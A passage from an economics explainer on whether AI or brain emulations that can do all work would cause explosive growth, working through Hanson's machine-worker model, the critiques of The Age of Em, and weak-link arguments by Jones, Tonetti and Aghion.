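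The usual criticism of growth theory, that its results depend on exact parameter values, doesn't apply to explosive growth under full automation. Additive technology doesn't rule out acceleration either. If TFP kept rising by the amount that Jones and colleagues estimate, and machines could do all the work, capital growth that began at 10% a year would reach about 14% after fifty years. That is several times faster than any growth the world economy has sustained, though far short of a singularity.

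## How fast would an economy grow if workers could be copied?

Most of the explosive results in growth theory come from technology that improves faster as the economy gets bigger. Hanson asked how copyable workers would affect growth without that feedback. Hanson (1998) announced a first model, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, of an economy whose workers could be "uploads or AIs", an upload being a brain emulation. In the finished paper of 2001, Hanson kept his assumptions conservative so that nobody could attribute his results to an unusual model. In his model, technology improves at fixed rates regardless of the economy's size, and doubling every input less than doubles output.

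### When machine workers become worth building

The model starts from a production function with three inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

L is labour, M is computers that help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including education. Hanson separates computers from other capital because computer prices have fallen much faster. The exponents α, β and γ add up to less than 1.

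Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U. A machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person. Investors can immediately buy as many units of either kind of computer as they want, at the same price, P, per unit.

Someone who buys a computer gives up interest on the money and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. To be worth buying, a machine worker must therefore earn each year at least

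(I + d) × P

where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, d is about 35%. With interest at 5%, a machine worker that costs $100,000 has to earn about $40,000 a year. Firms start building machine workers once human wages are at least that high.

The hardware may already be cheap enough. If a computer as powerful as a brain costs $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the yearly cost would be about $7,000 at today's rate of price decline. This assumes software as efficient as the brain, which nobody has yet. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with present AI than with people. They cite a study which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved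 every year.

### From 4.3% to 45%

On a steady growth path the interest rate is constant, so ordinary capital grows as fast as output, at a rate g. Spending on computers also grows at g, but because prices fall at rate d, the number of computers grows at g + d. Human labour grows with population, at n, and technology improves at a rate a. Weighting each input by its exponent gives

g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + d)

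and collecting the terms in g gives

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

Once firms build machine workers, total labour can grow as fast as the number of computers. Labour's exponent then joins that of computers:

g = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

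- Without machine workers, growth is (1% + 0.38% + 0.69%) / 0.48, or 4.3%, and output doubles every 16 years.
- With machine workers, growth is (1% + 9.4%) / 0.23, or 45%, and output doubles every 18 months.

These are instantaneous rates, and 45% compounds to 57% over a full year.

Falling computer prices contribute about 41 of the 45 percentage points. Before the transition they affect growth only through the 2% weight on computers. Afterwards they affect it through a weight of 27%, and the extra output buys more workers as well as more equipment. Human population growth no longer affects the growth rate. The saving rate doesn't appear in either formula. People who save more have more machines at every date, but their economy grows no faster in the long run.

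The result is very sensitive to the exponents. Hanson raises all three by 20% and lowers technology growth so that the economy without machine workers grows as before. With machine workers, output then doubles in less than six months, because the exponents add up to 0.92 instead of 0.77, which shrinks the divisor from 0.23 to 0.08.

### Falling wages and rising incomes

While people do all the work, their wages rise with output per person, by 2.8% a year in the example. After the transition, no employer will pay a person more than it would cost to use a machine. The wage equals (I + d) × P, so it halves every two years along with the price of computers. Investors would probably demand a higher interest rate in an economy growing this fast. That would raise the wage once, but it would then keep falling.

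After ten years of growth at 45%, with each quantity set to 1 at the start:

| | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 90 |
| Output per person | 1 | 78 |
| Workers, human and machine | 1 | 2,900 |
| Wage | 1 | 0.03 |

The number of workers grows much faster than output, so output per worker falls as fast as the wage. Hanson calls this a Malthusian result because the number of workers grows until each earns only what it costs to add another. If machines cost less to sustain than people, the wage may fall below what a person needs to survive. Barnett (2025) raises the same possibility for AI in general in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, although wages rose as automation spread over the past two centuries.

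Average human income still rises, provided people keep a constant share of the capital. They could own machine workers directly, or lend the money to build them and be repaid from the machines' earnings. In the example, someone with an average amount of capital becomes very rich within a decade, while someone who lives only on wages loses 97% of their income.

### Jobs reserved for people

Some customers may want a person to serve them, perhaps for status. If such jobs keep a constant 5% weight in output, human labour still limits growth, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

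The effect on wages is much larger. Human workers as a group now earn a fixed share of output, so their wages grow by about 30% a year. They start from a lower level, because people who used to share 25% of output now crowd into jobs that earn only 5% of it. At 30% growth, wages would take between five and six years to regain their old level. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as work in which people might still prefer people. They add that economic theory can't predict what such services will be worth.

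Hanson also checks whether people would change how many hours they work. If they value leisure and get some satisfaction from work, they settle on a constant number, which is lower once wages are negligible.

### Learning by doing

Hanson departs from fixed rates of progress in only one variation. General technology now improves with all the output the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ. Computers get cheaper with their accumulated use, raised to a power ψ. Steady growth becomes

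g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

When φ is 0.23 and ψ is 0.89, the formula reproduces the economy's 16-year doubling time and the two-year halving of computer prices. Hanson then shifts a little of labour's weight to machines.

| Weight of human labour | Weight of computers | Doubling time, fixed rates of progress | Doubling time, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 16 years | 16 years |
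| 0.241 | 0.029 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 0.03 | 14 years | none: growth keeps accelerating |

(The 13 months are Hanson's figure. His rounded values of φ and ψ give about 15.)

The economy becomes explosive when machines take over 4% of human work. This result is hard to believe, and it comes from setting ψ at 0.89. At that value, each doubling of experience cuts the price of computers by 46%, and the computers' weight in the formula is nine times larger. The divisor in the first row is already below 0.1, so a small change can push it to zero. Setting ψ at 0.89 also assumes that experience caused the whole historical fall in prices, when some of it surely came from research that would have gone ahead anyway. Hanson offers the variation as a demonstration and returns to fixed rates for the rest of the paper.

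### Automating one job at a time

In the simple model, computers play a small part in the economy until machine workers can suddenly do everything. Hanson's more realistic version arranges jobs along a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do every job below a border, b, and people do the rest. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that takes over one job also raises the productivity of people in the remaining ones. How far slow jobs hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution between jobs, which Hanson sets at 1.

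At the border, a person costs as much as the computers that could do the same work:

wage = (human advantage at the border) × (yearly cost of a computer)

Cheaper computers lower wages, but they also shift the border between human and computer work towards jobs at which people have a larger advantage, which raises wages. The model can therefore explain why two centuries of automation raised wages and still predict that they will fall. If human advantage has a ceiling, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, but they can keep growing if that advantage has no ceiling and rises steeply enough.

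Hanson estimates that computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. This assumes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark as in the job at the 25% mark.

The shift requires the ratio of output per person to computer prices to rise about ninefold. A factor of three comes from the larger human advantage, and another from people crowding into a third as many jobs. In four years, computer prices fall to a quarter of their initial level and output per person rises 2.4-fold, so the ratio rises about 9.6-fold, slightly more than required.

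The speed of the shift in this example depends mainly on the price of computers. It depends less on the assumed growth of 22%, which is already explosive and could make the argument seem circular. If output per person grew by only 2.8% a year, the same shift would take about six years. The threefold difference in human advantage, which Hanson chose only for illustration, matters more. With a hundredfold difference and 2.8% growth, the shift would take 15 years.

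### Does it matter if the copies are imperfect?

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Newcomers with the same skills as the natives only add to the number of workers. If their skills differ, both groups can specialise, and a large supply of one group makes the other more valuable. One of Trammell and Korinek's models assumes that natural resources are in fixed supply and that all technological progress makes machines more productive. If resources earn 5% of income, wages in this model rise when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. If fixed inputs earn 23%, the share left over by Hanson's exponents, the threshold falls to a little above 4.

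Wages would therefore fall only if machines were very close substitutes for human workers. Emulations would be closer substitutes than most machines, since each copy would start with the original's skills.

Economists who assume perfect substitution can still disagree about wages. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also ties the wage to the cost of the computing that could replace a person, but he concludes that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they had produced before. Total output would then rise, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently.

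Restrepo acknowledges that his argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Hanson's economy, people in the AI-free zone would also need tools, buildings and land, for which they would have to compete with the owners of machine workers.

Trammell and Korinek show that this competition can lower wages even when land is not scarce. In a model based partly on Hanson's, cheaper robots draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive. Wages fall if the rate at which robots improve, multiplied by equipment's share of output, exceeds the growth rate of general technology. With Hanson's figures, the product is 17% a year and general technology grows by 1%, so wages would fall by about 16% a year. That is slower than in Hanson's model, but it would still halve wages roughly every four years.

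### Delays and worn-out machines

Hanson assumes that investors get their machines at once and that no machine ever wears out. Both premises look plainly unrealistic, but correcting them changes the timing and level of output more than its growth rate.

If every machine took a year to build, each input would reflect the output and prices of a year earlier, but inputs would still grow at the same pace, so growth would stay at 45%. The delay would reduce the level of output more than one might expect, because less output means fewer machines, which reduces output further. If people invested the same share of output as before, output would reach each level about four years later.

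Depreciation works in a similar way. If a fifth of machine workers wore out each year, the $100,000 machine in the earlier example would have to earn $60,000 a year instead of $40,000. Firms would wait a little over a year longer for prices to fall far enough. From then on, the number of machines would again grow at g + d, because replacing the worn-out ones takes a constant share of output.

### What if computers stop getting cheaper so fast?

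The growth rate depends far more on the price of computers. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years, and recent figures are close to that. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computation halves every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3. Performance per dollar improved little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

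Data covering longer periods show slightly slower improvement. In an earlier data set of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. But the chips' release prices also doubled about every five years, which implies that performance per dollar doubled roughly every two to two and a half years.

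Such trends can fade. Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly gain in ordinary microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They expect AI chips to run into the same limits, because manufacturers are already making components close to the size of atoms.

The table applies Hanson's formulas to different halving times and leaves his other values unchanged.

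| Computer prices halve every | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time with machine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 4.6% | 52% | 16 months |
| 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 3 years | 3.8% | 31% | 26 months |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 34 months |
| 9 years (microprocessors, 2008–2013) | 3.2% | 13% | 5 years |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

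Compounded over a full year, a growth rate of 31% becomes 37%, and 25% becomes 28%. Growth passes Davidson's 30% threshold if prices halve every 3.7 years or faster. If prices stop falling, copyable workers raise growth by only one and a half percentage points.

That last row seems to contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, who get explosive growth with constant hardware prices. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, whereas Hanson's exponents imply that land and other fixed inputs have a weight of 23%. If that weight were 5%, close to natural resources' current share of income, growth with constant computer prices would be 20%. Hanson thus makes optimistic assumptions about computers and pessimistic ones about land.

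A machine worker also needs software, whose price may not change in step with the price of hardware. In his last variation, Hanson lets only hardware get cheaper. He describes his results as robust to this change, but only their direction is, not their size. If software accounted for half of what computers and machine workers contribute, growth would be 25% instead of 45%, the same as if prices halved every four years.

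Today's AI software is improving faster than its hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold each year. At the slower of these rates, Hanson's formula gives a doubling time of about four months. But the formula applies only if the rate lasts, and these figures come from the technology's first few years. Thompson and colleagues note that algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits too.

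The harder problem is that Hanson's model assumes the price of computers falls at the same pace however many the economy builds. Spending on information-processing equipment is now below 2% of US output, according to Trammell and Korinek. After the transition in the model, at least 27% of output would go to computers and machine workers, and their number would more than double every year. Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for similarly assuming that computing power grows regardless of what happens in the rest of the economy.

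Growth on that scale could lower prices as producers gain experience from larger production runs, as in the learning-by-doing variation, though Thompson and colleagues consider such effects too small to matter here. They also suggest that materials such as rare earths could become scarce, which would raise prices. Trammell and Korinek reply that rare earths occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so supplies should last as long as there is enough energy to extract them.

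Even a temporary fall in prices could transform the economy. If prices kept falling for ten years after the transition and then stopped, growth would eventually drop back to 4.3%, but output would already be 90 times as large.

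## What would an economy of brain emulations be like, and does it tell us about AI?

Hanson's 2001 model treats machine workers as units of labour with a price. For more than two decades, he has also written about what such workers would be like if they were brain emulations, and about the society they would form. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, called them "uploads" and compared making one to moving old software to a new computer. The programmer must know the language the software is written in but doesn't need to know how the program works. Similarly, engineers might copy a brain before anyone understands intelligence, provided they understand the brain's smallest parts.

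They would need three technologies, which Hanson names in an interview, Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*:

- scans that show the brain in enough spatial and chemical detail
- models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones
- computers cheap enough to run the result

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected suitable brain scans and computers within a few decades and thought the models of brain cells might take longer. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls the emulations "ems" and describes their economy in detail, including its cooling pipes and swear words. If computers are the last technology to arrive, he expects a broad transition that people see coming, because ems would start out expensive and spread as their price fell. If the cell models arrive last, he expects a narrow transition without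 warning, because the scans and cheap hardware would already be available.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

In a 1994 essay, Hanson explains the fall in wages with the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy could also borrow the money for its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

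Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few willing ones are enough to lower the wage for contract law, because they keep copying themselves until it falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other lawyers lose their work, even though there are now more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one person. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people who will work for little, since their copies are the most likely to repay the loans.

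In the book, Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals. An employer could train one em intensively and then copy it, so training would cost almost nothing per worker.

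Many ems would be what Hanson calls "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and retire or end by the evening. Some people would regard ending this way as death. Hanson suggested in 1994 that others would think it no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and that the work would go to them.

The cost of hardware is a floor for an em's wage, because an em that earned less couldn't pay for its computer. As in the 2001 model, it is also a ceiling for the wage of a person doing the same job, so people would have to live on their investments. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, sums this up in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (Julian Simon was an economist who argued that a growing population makes people richer.)

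An em could also run faster or slower than a person. Hanson expects the hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed, from a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. The table assumes that an em at human speed costs $7,000 a year, which is what Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware price implied.

| Speed compared with a person | Cost per year | Time to do one year's work | Cost of that work |
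|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | $7 | 1,000 years | $7,000 |
| Same | $7,000 | 1 year | $7,000 |
| 1,000 times | $7 million | 9 hours | $7,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | $7 billion | 32 seconds | $7,000 |

A faster em finishes sooner but costs the same per task, so Hanson doesn't expect speed alone to raise growth much, though it would change how ems live. At 1,000 times human speed, which he takes as typical, a signal travelling 15 kilometres and back would seem to take a tenth of a second. Ems would have to live closer together than that to talk without noticeable delays, so he expects a few very dense cities. Retired ems could slow down and live very cheaply for as long as the civilisation around them lasted.

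### A doubling time of one month

In the 2008 essay, Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up. Factories can build workers faster than families can raise them, computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and using computers more would make them improve even faster. His 2001 model uses the first two reasons, and in it the economy grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. For the book, he chose a doubling time of one month.

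He arrives at it in two ways. One uses the time that machine shops and factories need to produce machines equal to those they contain, which he puts at one to three months. He adds the example of 3D printers, some of which can make half of their own parts in three days (quoted in Caplan's review, Econlib 2016). If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Today such machines can't multiply at that pace for long because they would run out of skilled people to work with them, a limit that ems would remove.

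This estimate covers only part of what an economy has to reproduce, because a machine shop buys its steel, electricity and building from others. In rich countries, all the buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth roughly three years of output. At today's productivity, an economy that invested everything it produced would need about three years to duplicate them. For Hanson's figure to hold, it would have to do so 36 times faster. He expects ems to put up modular buildings quickly and use less durable equipment, which would shorten the time, but a 36-fold reduction is a large one.

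The other estimate comes from growth modes, so it has the same problem of relying on two past jumps. The arithmetic is also loose. In 2008 Hanson put the past speed-ups at 60- to 250-fold, took the present doubling time as 15 years, and concluded that the next doubling time would be between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter range fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his constant-elasticity model.

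Caplan calls the forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, he says, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that removed its obstacles first might quickly dominate the rest. This is a good answer to the view that growth can't jump, but it gives much less support to a particular speed, since people took generations to overcome the obstacles to industry.

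Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two. At one doubling a month, output would grow between 4,000-fold and 17-million-fold in that time. If energy use grew in step with output, then after about a dozen doublings, or roughly a year, it would equal all the sunlight that falls on the earth's surface. Hanson expects ems to use computers that need far less energy per calculation, so output might grow beyond that point. To ems living at 1,000 times human speed, the era would still feel like one or two thousand years.

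### Would ems be slaves?

Caplan's other main objection is that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. Caplan (2016) argues that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, and neither would the law. Their human creators would choose docile brains to copy. They could find out exactly what an em was capable of by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, and then punish any copy that did less. He also thinks ems wouldn't be conscious, which in his view would make this a wonderful outcome for people and harmless to the ems.

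Hanson saw little reason to expect most ems to be slaves, though he never claimed that none would be. Most workers in history have not been slaves, even when competition was fierce. Threats of pain seem to work mainly for routine physical labour, whereas the originals of most ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by torture. The book adds that slavery would bring in little money. If a free em would earn barely more than its hardware costs, an owner would gain almost nothing by enslaving it.

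Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, raises a practical difficulty with supervising ems. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed and their owner checked on them once a day, nearly three years would pass for them between visits. Ems would therefore have to manage other ems, and the managers would have every reason to think that their workers had feelings.

The growth forecast hardly depends on this dispute. Whether an em is a slave or a free worker on subsistence wages, somebody has to pay for its hardware, and a factory can build another one just as quickly. Caplan himself accepts in Econlib that docile ems would make it easier to replace inefficient ways of working. The dispute does affect how we should judge such an economy and who would own it. Caplan expects people to own everything, including the ems, while Hanson expects people's share of total wealth to shrink even as they grow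 richer.

Caplan also argues that if ems were as independent as Hanson describes, people wouldn't stay rich for long. About a hundred generations of ems would pass in a calendar year, so even if each had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the yearly risk would be around 40%. Hanson answers that he offered "a reasonable hope" of peaceful retirement, not a guarantee, and that he based it on ems and people sharing the same laws and markets.

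### Does today's economics apply to them?

Much of the book infers how ems would behave from how people behave now. For example, Hanson expects ems to be married and religious more often than people are, because those traits are associated with higher productivity today. Caplan thinks this method fails if employers copy the most robot-like people they can find. Hanson challenged him to test the book on five randomly chosen pages, and Caplan did so and judged it about 80% wrong.

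The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, liked the book far more but doubted that ems would stay human for long. Employers could give them the equivalent of permanent stimulants without side effects, because ems have no bodies. They could also control an em's reward centres, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, to make it want only its work. Alexander expects an economy of workers who no longer fall in love or think about anything but work.

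In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that this underrates how useful the rest of the mind is. He argues that breaks make workers more productive however motivated they are, and that a wandering mind notices hidden problems. Workers who attend only to their task often lose out to those who also build relationships. He thinks thoughtless workers are unlikely to be the most productive, at least early on.

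Both critics have a stronger case against the book's sociology than against its economics. If workers can be copied and compete with each other, wages fall to the cost of hardware, whatever the workers' religion. But a prediction about religion or marriage requires a correlation among today's people to still hold after 1,000 of them are selected for copying and their minds are adjusted. Hanson's own confidence is modest. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% once he allows for the chance that they don't.

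It is also somewhat unclear what a doubling of output would mean. Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's review, asked what the ems would be producing every month, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and buildings. An economy could therefore double many times by adding more ems, without giving anyone twice as much to enjoy.

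### Which would come first?

The scenario requires ems to arrive before other AI that can do most jobs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says he asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5–10% of the way, which would put human-level AI two to four centuries away. Alexander objected that surveys of hundreds of AI researchers gave less than 50 years, and that Hanson seemed not to have asked a single neuroscientist when emulation would be possible. He added that engineers have seldom succeeded by copying biology. Cars don't have muscles, for example, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

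Other critics accepted that ems might come first but thought that they would build better AI within hours. A million excellent researchers running at a million times human speed could, on this view, do centuries of work almost at once. Hanson pointed out that such a team would cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the em economy would have to become enormous before it could afford one. He also argues that most innovation comes from people who build and use things, and that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. (Alexander noticed that the study the book cites for this is about government research on crops.)

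Hanson instead measures the gap in doublings of the economy. If the economy doubles every 15 years, three centuries of AI progress correspond to 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly. If half of the em economy's growth comes from building more ems instead of from new ideas, the remaining AI progress would take 20 months.

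This answers the claim that other AI would follow within hours, but it starts from the estimate of several centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that estimate implied. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists the capabilities an emulation requires: recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and modelling it digitally.

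Wiring maps have improved the most visibly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu, one of the report's authors, used the fly's wiring to simulate its brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly one five-hundredth of the animal's brain. That volume contains about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections.

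Mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would be a much larger undertaking. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years and the imaging would cost $200–300 million. Having people check the automated tracing of the connections would cost a further $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At the same price, checking the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion. A human map therefore depends on software that makes almost all of this checking unnecessary.

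Even a perfect map of which brain cells connect doesn't fully show how strongly they affect one another, how they respond to hormones, or how the connections change as the animal learns. Researchers need recordings of living brains to fill in those details, and they can't yet record every neuron in a mouse's brain at once, let alone a person's. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but thirty years later Alexander still described the attempts to simulate it as a litany of failures.

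Computers may be the most advanced of Hanson's three technologies, although a detailed emulation could need far more computing power than the brain-equivalent figure Erdil and Besiroglu used. If computers are the most advanced, the scans or the cell models would arrive last, and Hanson expects a narrow transition in either case.

### What carries over to present AI

In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the state-of-the-field report, says that a language model is a brain simulator only "in a sense", whereas an emulation has to reproduce the architecture that gives rise to the behaviour. A system's economic effects depend more on what it can do and what it costs than on its architecture, so some of Hanson's reasoning applies to both emulations and language models.

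What is true of copying emulations applies almost unchanged to AI. Once a developer has trained a system, it needs only hardware to run another copy with all the skills of the original. It can also start thousands of copies for one task and end them afterwards, as Hanson imagined for spurs.

The cost of running an AI system limits wages in the same way when several developers offer equally good systems. Competition then pushes the price of AI labour towards its running cost, and people who do the same work can't charge much more. A developer without close rivals can keep its price higher. Hanson made this point about uploads in 1994, comparing them to software that sells for far more than the cost of a copy because the seller has to recover what it spent on training.

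Buyers of AI can also pay for speed. As with ems, this gets them a result sooner but doesn't make each task cheaper, and it doesn't shorten steps that depend on the physical world, such as growing a crop or waiting for concrete to set.

Ems differ from present AI systems most importantly in their range of skills. Hanson's 2008 essay pictures tasks as a landscape, with the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage on the high ground, and machines as a rising sea. An em can do whatever its original could do, including things that nobody has listed or measured. The landscape therefore contains a wide plateau of tasks, and the sea covers nearly all of it at once when ems become slightly cheaper than people. Present AI systems became good at some tasks years before others, so the gradual version of Hanson's 2001 model, in which computers take over one job at a time, describes them better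 than the age of em does.

An em also keeps the motives of the person it was copied from. It wants to go on living, fears torture, and cares about friends and reputation. Hanson derives the book's cities, clans and politics from such motives, so none of those predictions carry over to a system whose aims come from its training. His hope that ems would respect human property also fails to carry over, at least in part, because it depends on ems having human friends and their own retirement to protect.

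Finally, Hanson assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to redesign beyond small adjustments. An em therefore stays about as skilled as the person it was copied from, and its price falls mainly because hardware gets cheaper. Developers of present AI change both what the systems can do and how much computation they need, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling several times faster than the price of chips. A forecast based on hardware prices alone could be wrong by many years, in either direction, about when AI will compete with people in a given job.

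Hanson has kept his growth forecast while tying it less closely to ems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects a transition sometime in the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, whether as ems or in a more alien form.

He has been slow to see machine learning as the start of that transition. In 2016 he said he remembered earlier AI demonstrations that were just as impressive for their time. He and Keller Scholl later studied automation in 832 American occupations between 1999 and 2019, and found no change in the features that make a job easy to automate. Their data end before language models came into wide use.

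## What could keep growth slow even if AI does most work?

Growth theory and Hanson's models predict explosive growth when machines can do every job. Much of that growth disappears if people still have to do a small part of the work and nothing can substitute for that part. Jones and Tonetti expect such tasks, or weak links, to restrain growth.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones uses computers to illustrate the problem. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do an enormous calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing and which hypothesis to test.

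The same thing can happen within a single job. In slides for his 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

### The weak-link formula

Suppose machines become able to do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If those tasks used to account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

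(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula comes from the constant-elasticity production function. When σ is below 1, each task contributes a term that shrinks as the task becomes more plentiful, and output rises as the sum of the terms falls. A free task contributes nothing, so the sum drops from 1 to 1 − s. At σ = 0.5, output is simply one divided by that sum.

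| Share of costs that becomes free | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The software and one-third rows come from Jones and Tonetti, who estimate that people who do cognitive work earn roughly a third of all income. At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth larger.

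The argument for slow growth depends on σ being below 1, since at 1 a single free task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti again cite computers as evidence. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. Computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are also below 1, and in Jones and Tonetti's model σ can't be higher than that elasticity.

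This evidence is about how well one task substitutes for another. It doesn't show how many tasks people will keep, because machines can completely replace people at a task even when no other task can substitute for it.

The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their old job, so it understates the eventual gains. If AI did all cognitive work for free, the people who used to do it could move into the remaining jobs. If cognitive workers, other workers and capital each earn a third of income, and the cognitive workers are just as good at the other jobs, this move raises the total gain in output from 19% to 48% at σ = 0.3, and from 50% to 100% at σ = 0.5.

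### How automation can produce steady growth

Machines have been taking over work for at least 150 years, but US growth has stayed near 2%. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use weak links to explain how both can be true. With σ at 0.5, their production function is

Y = A / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L)

where b is the share of tasks that machines do. If people's share, 1 − b, falls by 1% a year, the labour term (1−b)²/L shrinks by about 2% a year, because the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Investment raises K until the capital term shrinks at the same pace. Output then grows by about 2% a year, even if A and the number of workers never change.

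In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing nearly every task, yet capital's share of income settles at around a third. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967, and others named it "cost disease". Farming, for example, became far more productive and shrank as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to speed up took a growing share.

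The explanation works only if automation is the only kind of technical progress. If existing machines also improve, as when tractors replaced ploughs and later gained satellite navigation, growth generally doesn't stay steady. In one simulation, A rises by 2% a year and automation advances just fast enough to keep capital's share constant, and growth keeps accelerating. Aghion and colleagues get closer to the American record by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty years of none. This shows that steady growth is possible alongside automation, but gives little reason to expect it.

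They apply the same reasoning to research. When machines take over some research tasks, each researcher can concentrate on the rest, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. Suppose people's share of research tasks falls by 2% a year and σ is 0.5. Effective research effort then grows by 4% a year even if the number of researchers stays constant. If β is 3, technology improves by 1.3% a year. Gradual automation could therefore make up for slower population growth without causing explosive growth.

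### When growth still explodes

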